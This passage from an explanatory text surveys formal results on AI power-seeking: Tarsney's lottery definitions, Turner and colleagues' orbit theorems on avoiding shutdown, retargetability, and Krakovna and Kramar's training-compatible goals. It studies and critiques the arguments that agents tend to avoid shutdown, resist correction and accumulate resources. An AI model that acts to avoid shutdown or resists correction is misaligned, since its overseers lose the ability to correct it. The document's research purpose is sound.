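Tarsney uses decision trees instead of MDPs, so he does not have to assume that an agent adds up discounted rewards. The agent moves through a tree, where some forks are choices and others are chance events, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. It assigns each outcome a utility and maximises expected utility. Each plan produces a lottery, which is a probability for every outcome. Tarsney gives four precise definitions of when one position offers a wider range of lotteries, and so more power, than another.

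To test whether agents would seek power in each sense, he imagines an agent whose utility function is drawn at random from a distribution. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no pattern of utilities, and have zero probability of giving every outcome the same utility. Utilities need not be uniformly distributed or independent. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if, for any two options, the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to choose it. Each property must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

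Under the simplest definition, inclusion, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Suppose one door leads only to the workshop, and another offers a choice between the workshop and the office. A robot that prefers the office will take the door with the choice. A robot that prefers the workshop can get there through either door, so it picks one at random. If the robot is never indifferent between the two places, it takes the door with the choice 75% of the time. Tarsney proves that this kind of power is strictly convergent. It is not absolutely convergent, because a robot that prefers the workshop has no reason to favor the door with the choice.

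Interiority is a stricter condition, which requires the wider set to extend beyond the narrower one in every direction. Suppose one option sends the robot to the workshop, the office or the garden with equal probability, and a second lets it raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. The second option gives the robot a better chance of reaching whichever place it likes best, so every robot that isn't indifferent among all three prefers it. Tarsney proves that power in this sense is absolutely convergent.

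Neither definition can compare the charging room with the cupboard, because each room gives access to a place that the other does not. Permuted inclusion can compare them because it lets outcomes swap labels first. If the cupboard and the workshop swap labels, the cupboard's only outcome becomes one of the four that the charging room offers. The charging room therefore has more power in this sense, and a random robot that is never indifferent will choose it with probability 4/5.

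In general, though, permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent. Tarsney's counterexample has three outcomes:

| Option | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Go down, then choose the first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Go down, then choose the second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into one of the two lower ones, so going down gives more power. But agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 all go up, and agents with the opposite preference all go down. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would go down without it, so a random agent is equally likely to go up or down.

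Permuted interiority, Tarsney's fourth definition, restores strict convergence by combining label-swapping with room to adjust in every direction. Suppose one option gives a 60% chance of the workshop and 20% each for the office and the garden. Another starts with a 60% chance of the office and 20% each for the other two, but lets the robot add 20 percentage points to any place by taking 10 from each of the others. Robots that prefer the office choose the adjustable option, and robots that strongly prefer the workshop choose the fixed one. Robots that only slightly prefer the workshop also choose the adjustable one, because the adjustment is worth more to them than the better starting odds, so more than half of all robots choose the adjustable option.

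### Is this true by definition?

Gallow's remark that some definitions make the value of power trivial was about power defined by the agent's own ends. Inclusion and interiority compare sets of lotteries without reference to what the agent wants. The remark may seem to apply to them anyway, because it is unsurprising that agents like having more to choose from, and Tarsney grants that his proofs for these two are elementary.

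Tarsney also gives two reasons why the results matter. First, they cover more specific claims about the usefulness of survival, information and resources, although he calls the link to resources more tenuous because it assumes that a resource helps with every possible end. Second, they have consequences for how much risk an agent will accept to gain power, which depends on the agent's goals. Suppose the robot in the three-place example can get the adjustable lottery only by accepting some chance of ending up in the place it likes least. It will accept a risk of up to 1/3 if it values one place at 1 and the other two at 0, but only up to 1/9 if it values two places at 1 and the third at 0.

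These replies answer the charge of triviality better than they answer the worry that few real choices meet such strict conditions. Tarsney compares his results to theorems about free information, which economists and philosophers find instructive even though information is almost never free. This is a reasonable defence of an idealised model, but it doesn't show how closely any real choice resembles that model.

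### Options that no definition can rank

Unlike POWER, Tarsney's four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. He proves this is unavoidable, because no ranking of all possible positions is convergent for every distribution that meets his conditions.

In the proof, an agent chooses between two kinds of control, a veto and a boost. With four outcomes, a veto lets the agent rule out one and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. Tarsney calls an agent easy to please if it finds most outcomes very good, and hard to please if it finds most of them very bad.

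| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent takes the veto to protect itself from the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent takes the boost to improve its chance of the one good outcome. A population made up almost entirely of either type can still favor no outcome overall, because each of the four is equally likely to be the exceptional one. Ranking the veto first is therefore wrong for the hard-to-please population, ranking the boost first is wrong for the easy-to-please population, and ranking them equally is wrong for both.

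Numerical measures have the same problem. One that Tarsney considers is the highest probability that the agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over every possible set. With four outcomes, this average is about 0.65 for both the veto and the boost. The usual calculation of POWER, which treats each utility as an independent uniform random number, gives both options an expected utility of 0.6. Each measure therefore rates the two options as equal, even though nearly all agents in one population would choose the veto and nearly all agents in the other would choose the boost.

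An observer can therefore be ignorant of an agent's goals in two ways. The observer may not know which outcomes the agent favours, in which case inclusion or interiority can still support a prediction. The observer may also not know whether the agent's utilities are mostly high, mostly low, tightly clustered or split into two groups, and in many choices the prediction depends on this. POWER produces a complete ranking because its user chooses a distribution that specifies this information.

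Tarsney argues that predictions become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can offer higher expected utility, so an agent that could choose absolute power would have no reason to prefer the veto or the boost, which both fall short of it. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly.

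Even then, the agent's alternatives matter. Suppose an agent could bring about any of the four outcomes with 99% probability, the remaining 1% being spread evenly over the others. The hard-to-please agent's expected utility would rise from 1/2 with the boost to 0.99. The easy-to-please agent would do slightly worse than with the veto, which already guarantees it a good outcome. Tarsney allows for such cases, and for cases in which seeking power requires large sacrifices. He expects convergence to reveal little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals have nothing close to absolute power and pursuing power often means giving up things like a quiet private life.

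## Do most reward functions favour moving to powerful states?

In some environments, most reward functions do favour moving to powerful states, although "most" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. Turner and colleagues proved this in the 2021 version of their paper for environments where one set of options contains a copy of another. They take any reward function, reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting versions favour each option. A modeller can start from a reward function that favours shutdown, but the count also includes every version that gives shutdown's reward to another state.

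### Swapping the rewards of two rooms

The environment with two rooms and an off switch shows how the proof works. Each room has an upper and a lower state past its entrance, and the agent can stay in any of these four states except the upper one in the left room.

If only the lower state on the left gives reward, at one point per step, the best policy goes left. Swapping the rewards of matching states in the two rooms (entrance, upper and lower) moves that reward to the lower state on the right, so the best policy then goes right.

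This swap reverses the preference of every reward function that favours left over right. Anything the agent can do in the left room has a counterpart in the right room, so after the swap it can collect on the right whatever it could collect on the left before. On the left, it can now collect no more than it could on the right before.

The reverse doesn't always hold. Suppose both upper states give one point per step and no other state gives any. The agent goes right because it can stay in the upper state there and collect the point every step. On the left, it could collect the point only every other step. Swapping the rooms leaves this reward function unchanged, so it still favours going right. So every reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right, but some that favour right have no partner that favours left.

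### Visit distributions, copies and orbits

To make this argument exact, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by how often it brings the agent to each state. A visit distribution gives every state x a discounted number of visits:

visits to x = (chance of being in x now) + γ × (chance after one step) + γ² × (chance after two steps) + …

When γ is 0.9, an agent that stays in the lower left state for ever makes 10 discounted visits to that state and none to any other. If it alternates between the two left-hand states, starting in the lower one, it makes about 5.26 discounted visits to the lower state and 4.74 to the upper. Multiplying each state's discounted visits by its reward and adding up the results gives the value of the policy.

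Let F(s) be the set of all visit distributions that the agent can produce from state s. The lower left state has two, one for staying and one for alternating. The lower right state has three, because the agent can also move up and stay there.

A set of visit distributions X contains a copy of another set Y if some exchange φ, which swaps states in pairs, turns every member of Y into a member of X. In symbols, φ·Y ⊆ X. For the two rooms, φ swaps the lower states with each other and the upper states with each other. Staying on the left then becomes staying on the right, and alternating on the left becomes alternating on the right. The agent can do both in the right room, so F(lower right) contains a copy of F(lower left).

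The same exchange turns a reward function R into a new one, φR. Let V with a subscript be the optimal value under the reward function named there, and suppose that under R the lower left state is worth more than the lower right one. Then

V_φR(right) ≥ V_R(left) > V_R(right) ≥ V_φR(left).

The first inequality holds because the right room contains a copy of everything available on the left. The second is our starting assumption. The last holds because whatever the agent can do on the left under φR matches something it can do on the right under R. So φR ranks the right-hand state higher.

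The orbit of R contains every reward function that can be made by reshuffling R's rewards among the states. In this environment of eight states, a reward function with eight different rewards has an orbit of 8! = 40,320 members. If one state has a reward of 1 and the other seven have a reward of 0, the orbit has eight members. R and φR belong to the same orbit, and φ never maps two different reward functions to the same one. The members that favour the smaller set of options therefore cannot outnumber those that favour the larger.

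This leads to the formal meaning of "most". Suppose f and g are two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as the optimal values of two states. Then f is at least as large as g for most reward functions if, in every orbit,

|{R' : f(R') > g(R')}| ≥ |{R' : f(R') < g(R')}|,

where the vertical bars mean "the number of" and R' ranges over the orbit. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit. The definition doesn't require a majority of the whole orbit to favour f, because members that rank f and g equally don't count for either side. A drawn vote also satisfies it.

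Draws do happen. In the orbit with a single point, three members favour going left and three favour going right, according to which room has the point. The other two put the point at the junction or in the shutdown state and favour neither door over the other. With two points in different states, the orbit has 28 members, and going right wins when γ is 0.9:

| Position of the two points | Favour right | Favour left | Favour neither |
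|---|---|---|---|
| Junction and one other state | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Shutdown and a state in one of the rooms | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Both in the same room | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| One in each room | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The margin comes from the reward functions that put a point in each room. When one of the points is in the upper left state, the agent can collect it only every other step, and a point in either inner state on the right is worth more.

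### More options, more POWER

Turner and colleagues first apply this reasoning to POWER. If F(s) contains a copy of the visit distributions that matter from another state s', then s has at least as much POWER as s' for most reward distributions. The result holds at every discount rate and for every distribution whose rewards have fixed upper and lower limits. The orbit here consists of reshuffled reward distributions. A single reward function counts as a distribution that gives that function probability 1, so the result also covers cases where an observer knows exactly what the agent is maximising.

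A visit distribution matters only when it is the only best choice for at least one reward function and discount rate. Alternating between the two right-hand states doesn't qualify, because staying in the better one is always at least as good. Alternating on the left qualifies because the agent can't stay in the upper state.

An earlier example gave reward only for shutdown, which made shutdown the state with the highest POWER. The orbit of that reward distribution has eight members. Shutdown has more POWER than the lower right state under the original distribution, and less under the two that put the reward in the upper or lower right state. Under the other five, both states have a POWER of zero. So twice as many members of the orbit favour the lower right state as favour shutdown.

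Each vote compares only two states. The left room usually has at least as much POWER as shutdown, and the right room usually has at least as much as the left, but these results may rely on different members of the orbit, so they don't establish that most members rank all three states in that order.

### Keeping options open

A similar result compares actions. Suppose the visit distributions that begin with one action contain a copy of those that begin with another. Under further conditions, the first action leads to at least as much POWER as the second and is at least as likely to be optimal, for most reward functions or reward distributions and at every discount rate. The junction meets all these conditions, with going right as the first action and going left as the second.

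| Condition | Needed for the claim about | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Going right contains a copy of going left | POWER and optimality | Swapping the rooms turns the four ways of going left into four of the six ways of going right |
| Going left does not lead back to the junction | POWER | The agent cannot leave the left room |
| No other action leads into either room | Optimality | Shutting down leads only to the shutdown state |

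The last condition matters because the junction might also have a shortcut straight to the inner states of the right room. If only the lower left state gives reward, the agent goes left. After the swap, only the lower right state gives reward, and the agent takes the shortcut instead of the ordinary right-hand door. Fewer reward functions could then favour that door than the left one, even though it leads to the room with more options.

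One of the two extra ways of going right is to go straight to the upper state and stay there. If only the upper state gives reward, this is the single best choice, so some reward functions strictly favour going right.

When every reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, reshuffling the rewards doesn't change the distribution, so its orbit has one member. The claim about votes then means that going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, going right is optimal about 47% of the time, going left about 29% and shutting down about 24%. When γ is close to 0, only the reward on the next step matters, and each choice is optimal a third of the time.

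Turner and colleagues also mention a robot that has to cross a room containing a vase. Breaking the vase removes some options and adds none, so their result suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it immediately. This looks considerate, but it has the same source as the tendency to avoid shutdown.

### Where patient agents end up

Few environments contain exact copies of whole paths. Turner and colleagues therefore prove further results for agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. For these agents, rewards along the way have no effect on the average, and only the long-run pattern of visits matters. This pattern is the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. From the junction, there are six patterns:

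- staying in the lower left state
- alternating between the two left-hand states
- remaining shut down
- staying in the upper right state
- staying in the lower right state
- alternating between the two right-hand states

The main theorem compares two sets of long-run patterns the agent can reach from the same state. Suppose the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, and no pattern in either set shares a state with any outside pattern that is uniquely best for some reward function. Then, for most reward functions, ending up in the larger set is optimal at least as often as ending up in the smaller one.

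Environments with a regular structure often satisfy this. If a robot can move around three similar rooms, its long-run patterns fall into three matching sets, one for each room. Suppose it reaches a fork where one door leads permanently to two of the rooms and the other to the third. The theorem implies that most reward functions favour the door to two rooms, even if the corridors behind the doors differ, because what happens in the corridors doesn't affect the long-run average.

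A corollary compares ending up in one particular state, where the agent can stay for ever, with ending up anywhere else. If there is a second such state, ending up elsewhere is optimal at least as often. If there is a third, ending up elsewhere wins some votes rather than tying them all.

This is not a reason to avoid passing through the chosen state. For example, a robot could idle for ever in the middle of a room. The corollary implies that most reward functions don't make this optimal, but the robot may still cross that spot on its way elsewhere.

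### Pac-Man and the off switch

A terminal state is different because an agent that enters it stays there, so if ending up in such a state is rarely optimal, entering it is rarely optimal either. This additional step turns the corollary into a result about avoiding shutdown.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with *Pac-Man*, the video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of movement but remove the score, so that any reward function over the game's states is possible. In their example, going left kills the player immediately and leads to a terminal "game over" state that shows the final layout of the maze. Going in other directions leaves thousands of long-run patterns available that the player can't reach by going left. For most reward functions, the player therefore does at least as well by not going left.

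Removing the score matters because a player who wants points has an obvious reason to stay alive. The theorem shows that the tendency to stay alive doesn't depend on wanting points, but it concerns only this immediate death. Each game-over state has its own final layout, so the alternatives include dying later in a different part of the maze, and some reward functions will favour one of those deaths.

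The tendency is stronger than the guarantee of "at least as often" when there are many alternatives. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) addresses whether more copies imply a stronger tendency, which Turner and colleagues had left open. For a small example environment, it raises the lower bound on the share of each orbit for which avoiding shutdown is optimal from one-half to three-quarters.

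The environment with two rooms shows where the figure of three-quarters comes from. Besides the shutdown state, the agent can stay for ever in three states, the lower left one and both inner states on the right. If a reward function strictly favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those three states makes that state better than shutdown. The three swaps give three different reward functions, and no other reward function that strictly favours shutdown produces any of the same three. For each member of the orbit that strictly favours shutdown, at least three others do not, so at most a quarter of the orbit strictly favours shutdown.

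If the agent can stay in any of n alternatives, the same argument gives a share of at most 1/(n + 1). *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* therefore suggests that perhaps only one in a million state-based reward functions makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

Like POWER, these counts depend on how the modeller divides up the states. Suppose there are five shutdown states, one for each posture in which the robot might switch off. In the orbit of reward functions that give one point in a single state, more members now favour some form of shutdown (five) than favour one of the rooms (four). The other members put the point at the junction or in an entrance, where it does not affect the long-run average.

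### From theorem to conjecture

In his thesis, Turner summarises the result by saying that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. That is a fair description of the theorem if "most" has its formal meaning and the agent maximises average reward. He adds that an agent with goals unlike ours would very probably resist correction. This second claim assumes that the environment gives the agent some way to resist, and that people are likely to give it one of the reward functions for which resisting is optimal.

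Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but have not proved, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. Their theorems do not identify particular states with holding money, computing hardware or influence, and their environments do not represent other agents as having goals of their own. Applying the theorems to money would require a model in which having money gives access to a larger set of long-run patterns that contains a copy of the patterns available without it.

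Part of the result also covers only agents that maximise average reward, not those that discount the future slightly. The half about POWER extends to both. POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER in the limit also does so at discount rates sufficiently close to 1. Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to extend the other half, about which long-run patterns are optimal, to agents that discount.

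### When seeking POWER is a detour

An action that seeks less POWER can be optimal more often than one that seeks more, as in the environment where it was optimal twice as often. The following layout reproduces that result. From the start, the agent can go to a lounge or a hall. It can stay in the lounge or go from there to the hall. The hall leads to two bedrooms, which the agent can't leave.

An agent in the lounge can still end up in the lounge or either of the two bedrooms, so with uniform rewards and γ close to 1, its POWER is 3/4. An agent in the hall can end up only in one of the bedrooms, so its POWER is 2/3. Going to the lounge is therefore the power-seeking action.

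For a third of reward functions, the lounge has the highest reward of the three places, and agents with those reward functions go there and stay. For the other two-thirds, one of the bedrooms has the highest reward. Those agents go straight to the hall, because going through the lounge would mean spending one extra step there and one fewer in the better bedroom.

The two measures disagree because POWER is an average, so it reflects the size of differences in reward. An agent that prefers the lounge would lose a lot by going to the hall, because it could never come back. An agent that prefers a bedroom loses only one step's difference in reward by going through the lounge, which is negligible when γ is close to 1. The probability of being optimal depends only on which action is better, not on how much better it is.

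Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, suggested a less abstract version, which appears in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. Trade school keeps all three careers available, because the student can still go to college afterwards. But if each career is equally likely to be a student's favourite, two-thirds of students should go straight to college.

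This example rules out a general theorem that optimal agents head for the most powerful states. A powerful state may be too far out of the way, depending on where the agent starts. The two measures do agree at forks where each action leads permanently to a separate set of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. The choice between the lounge and the hall is not such a fork, because both lead to the same bedrooms.

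### What the proofs require

The theorems cover environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows which state it is in. In most real tasks, the agent can observe only part of the state. The theorems also assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, and Turner and colleagues note that trained systems rarely do so in complicated environments. They expect their main conclusions to carry over. Turner's thesis extends the theorems to a wide range of other decision-making procedures.

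The result about keeping options open requires the copies to be exact. Suppose the door to the right room has a 1% chance of shutting the agent down. Every way of going right then includes some chance of ending up in the shutdown state, while no way of going left does. No swap of states can turn the left-hand visit distributions into right-hand ones, so the result no longer applies. But with uniform rewards and γ close to 1, going right would still be the choice most likely to be optimal, which is why Turner and colleagues list "almost similar" sets as a subject for future work.

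Counting the reward functions in an orbit also gives each one equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to specify some than others.

### Rewards for whole histories

The last requirement is that the reward function assigns rewards to states. If it assigns them to whole histories instead, the tendency to avoid shutdown can become much stronger or disappear, depending on what the histories include.

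In a simple example, a robot presses a red or a green button on each of ten steps, and a lamp shows the colour it has just pressed. But if the robot presses red on the first step, it switches itself off, and the lamp stays dark whatever the robot presses afterwards. After the tenth step, the lamp keeps its last colour for ever.

| What the reward depends on | Possible results if the robot stays on | Possible results if it switches off | Largest share of an orbit that can strictly favour switching off |
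|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot is on or off at the end | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The final colour of the lamp | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| The whole sequence of lamp colours | 512 | 1 | 1/513 |
| The whole sequence of button presses | 512 | 512 | 1/2 |

The second row is for a state-based reward and an agent that cares only about the long-run average. In the third row, a robot that stays on can produce 2⁹ = 512 different sequences of colours over the nine remaining steps, while a robot that switches off can produce only darkness. Staying on is therefore at least as good as switching off for nearly every reward function in any orbit.

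In the last row, the button presses can earn reward. The robot can still press buttons after it has switched off. These presses have no effect, but a reward function may value one sequence of them above another. Every sequence that begins with green has a counterpart that begins with red and continues in the same way. Swapping the rewards of each sequence and its counterpart turns any reward function that favours staying on into one that favours switching off, and vice versa, so the two groups are equal in size. If someone picked such a reward function at random, the robot's optimal behaviour would look like random twitching.

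The same thing can happen with state-based rewards if the state includes a complete record of past actions. For example, the state of a sales chatbot might be all the text it has written, including messages it sends after the customer has closed the window. Every message then leads to a new state, and the same number of further texts can follow each one. No message keeps more options open than another, so most reward functions don't favour any particular message. A chatbot rewarded for sales might still have a strong reason to manipulate the customer, but that reason would come from its specific reward function.

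Adding a log of past actions to a machine lengthens the list of things that a reward function might reward, without changing what the machine can do in the world. Nobody would write most of the extra reward functions, such as one that rewards pressing green twice after switching off, so the tie they produce is weak evidence about real machines. But an engineer would be just as unlikely to assign a separate reward to each of the 513 sequences of lamp colours, and the largest majority in the table depends on reward functions of that kind.

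## Do the results hold for trained agents as well as optimal ones?

The theorems extend to many agents that do not choose optimally. Applying them to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning requires further assumptions about what a network learns in training. Turner, who helped prove the theorems, now rejects some of those assumptions.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces optimality with a property called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The parameters might be the rewards engineers set before training, or the utilities a planner assigns to outcomes.

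### A ghost, a cherry and an apple

The paper's main example is a version of *Pac-Man* with three possible endings. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. The table shows what four kinds of agent do under each assignment.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann agent's chance of survival | Satisficer's chance of survival |
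|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dies | Survives | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dies | Survives | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survives | Survives | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survives | Survives | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survives | Dies | above 0.999 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survives | Dies | above 0.999 | 1 |

The maximiser picks the ending with the highest utility, so it survives under four of the six assignments and dies under the other two. The minimiser picks the ending with the lowest utility and also survives under four. The Boltzmann agent chooses each ending with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of that ending's utility, so it usually picks the best one. The satisficer picks at random among the endings worth at least 3. It is more likely to survive than to die under two assignments, and equally likely to do either under the other four.

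The maximiser's pattern comes from the same kind of swap used earlier for the shutdown state. Each assignment of utilities that favours death can be turned into two that favour survival, one by swapping death's utility with the cherry's and the other by swapping it with the apple's.

To generalise this, call the smaller set of outcomes A (the ghost) and the larger one B (the cherry and the apple), and write θ for the parameters. A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is a single way of reshuffling the parameters that turns every θ favouring A into one favouring B. It is n-fold retargetable if, in each orbit, there are n reshuffles that meet three conditions:

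- Each of them turns every θ that favours A into one that favours B.
- The new parameters are among those that the procedure is allowed to have.
- Two different reshuffles never produce the same new parameters, even from different starting points.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, every orbit contains at least n times as many parameter settings that favour B as settings that favour A. Their proof starts with the k settings in an orbit that favour A. Each of n reshuffles turns these into k settings that favour B, and the n batches don't overlap, so at least nk settings favour B. For the maximiser in *Pac-Man*, n and k are both 2, which gives the four assignments that favour survival.

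The parameters need not describe a goal. Suppose a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends the player to the ghost only if the number is 1. Five of the six numbers lead to survival, and the theorem covers this procedure as well as a maximiser. It also covers a procedure that ignores its parameters and picks each ending with a probability of 1/3. This procedure meets the definition of "retargetable", even though nobody can redirect it, because no parameter setting makes it favour death. A procedure that always picks the ghost, which Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", does not meet the definition because no reshuffle changes its choice.

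Another theorem covers every procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that B contains n copies of A and that the swaps involved leave the whole set of options unchanged. All four agents in the table choose this way, as does an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best of them. Because only utilities affect these choices, two options that exchange utilities also exchange their chances of being chosen.

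This doesn't require the agent to be optimal, but it still assumes that the agent can choose any of the options. A learning agent may come across some outcomes easily and others almost never, in which case its choices depend on more than utility.

"Most" is also a poor guide when there are more than two sets of outcomes, because the comparisons can run in a circle. Suppose a procedure has three parameter settings and three outcomes, which it chooses with these probabilities:

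| Setting | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Outcome 1 is more likely than outcome 2 under two of the three settings, outcome 2 is more likely than outcome 3 under two, and outcome 3 is more likely than outcome 1 under two, so no outcome is more likely than each of the others under most settings.

### Leaving the first room of Montezuma's Revenge

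Turner and Tadepalli apply these ideas to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards are rare, which makes the game hard for learning algorithms. The player can jump or move up, down, left or right.

The first example is a bandit learner, a simple algorithm that tries actions, records their rewards and settles on the one that looks best. It chooses only the player's opening move and has 100 trials. On each trial, it explores with probability ε and otherwise repeats the best action it has found. Each action always gives the same reward, so one try is enough to learn its value. The chance that the learner never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)^100, or about 0.6% if ε is 0.2. It therefore behaves almost like a maximiser and is four-fold retargetable from "down" to the other four actions.

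That result has little to do with power. Suppose every opening move except "down" killed the player, leaving four fatal actions and one safe one. If rewards were assigned to actions, most assignments would lead the learner to choose a fatal one. If rewards were assigned to the states the player later reaches, most assignments would favour going down, because a living player can reach more states. Retargetability supports a conclusion about survival only if it concerns outcomes, and Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability over actions as both less worrying and less useful.

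The paper next considers an agent that can bring about whichever screen has the highest reward at step 1,000. Many more screens are possible for a player who has left the first room, since the player's score, items and surroundings may all differ. If the screens that require leaving outnumber the rest by at least n to one, then in every orbit at least n times as many reward functions favour a screen that requires leaving as favour one that doesn't. An agent that picked its final screen at random would usually leave too. The paper compares picking a screen this way to driving to a randomly chosen destination, and pressing buttons at random to turning the steering wheel at random.

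Finding the best screen a thousand steps ahead would take an exhaustive search, but real systems learn by trial and error. In the paper's last version of the game, an algorithm trains a network with a reward for each item the player holds at the end. DQN, a well-known deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room. Changing the rewards can't redirect it to outcomes it never finds, so it isn't retargetable out of the room.

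An algorithm that can explore three rooms beyond the first can reach the sword they contain, as well as the key in the first room. If the trained player stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it leave for the sword. But the paper's map lets the player finish with both items, so a player that found the best ending would leave the first room whenever both rewards were positive. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which is much better at exploring, to be even more retargetable.

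The steps in this argument have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| n-fold retargetability makes at least n times as many settings in every orbit favour B | Proof |
| Procedures that depend only on expected utility are retargetable towards sets that contain copies | Proof |
| The bandit learner is four-fold retargetable | Proof, if it explores often enough |
| An agent that picks the best final screen tends to leave the room | Proof, given that more screens require leaving |
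| A learning algorithm that explores several rooms can be retargeted out of the first | Semi-formal argument |
| A procedure that gradually approaches a retargetable one shows the same tendency after finite time | Conjecture |
| More impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable | Speculation, in the authors' own words |
| Different rewards instil different internal goals, so advanced reinforcement learning will mostly produce agents that seek power | Speculation, in the authors' own words |

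In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli thought that reinforcement-learning agents posed no danger of resisting their designers only because they could not learn the long sequences of actions this would take. On this view, the protection disappears as algorithms improve. They also acknowledged that an agent might seek power in line with human interests, such as a map-making robot that people would want to keep itself running.

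### Goals that fit the training

Even if training gives an agent a goal, the behaviour that engineers choose to reward rules out many possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether agents would still tend to avoid shutdown once those goals are ruled out. They argue that training cannot rule out preferences about situations that never arise in it.

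"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's actions were the best available in every state it visited during training. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both goals that fit this training perfectly. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation despite receiving correct feedback throughout training.

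Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a state it has never visited, where one action shuts it down and the others don't. The shutdown state is also new to it, and it cannot get back to any state from its training. Since training says nothing about the rewards of these new states, reshuffling them turns one compatible goal into another. (This also requires that the agent could not have reached the new states during training by acting differently. If it could have, a large reward in one of them might have changed which action was best.)

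In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas it can return to some other states again and again. Suppose it can reach a certain state in d steps and stay there. The discounted number of visits is then

γ^(d − 1)/(1 − γ).

A state qualifies for the argument if this value is greater than 1. When γ is 0.9, states up to 22 steps away qualify, and when γ is 0.99, states up to 459 steps away do. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, shutdown must have a higher reward than every qualifying state. Swapping shutdown's reward with a qualifying state's makes going to that state better than shutting down, because the agent can collect the high reward there repeatedly. With n qualifying states, these swaps produce n different goals. By the theorem on retargetability, at least n times as many goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown as favour it.

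Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent cannot reach any training state from its new situation.

The ban on negative rewards matters because if every reward were negative, an agent that stayed on would receive a negative reward on every step, but only one if it shut down. If the agent were patient enough, every reshuffling would then favour shutdown. The models in earlier sections avoid this because the agent keeps collecting the shutdown state's reward for ever, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which options it prefers.

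The assumption that shutdown is new to the agent also excludes the obvious precaution of shutting it down many times during training and rewarding it for complying. With that training, the compatible set would determine the agent's attitude to shutdown in those situations, but it might not in different ones.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as analytic rather than experimental, and notes that it replaces the idealised assumption of optimality with another about compatibility with training. The paper leaves open whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

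### Reward as a training signal

Krakovna and Kramar allow for an agent that learns a goal different from its training reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, goes further and argues that reward isn't best understood as a goal at all. His essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly to make rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest version, after the agent takes an action in some state,

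change in parameters = step size × reward × ∇ log π(action | state).

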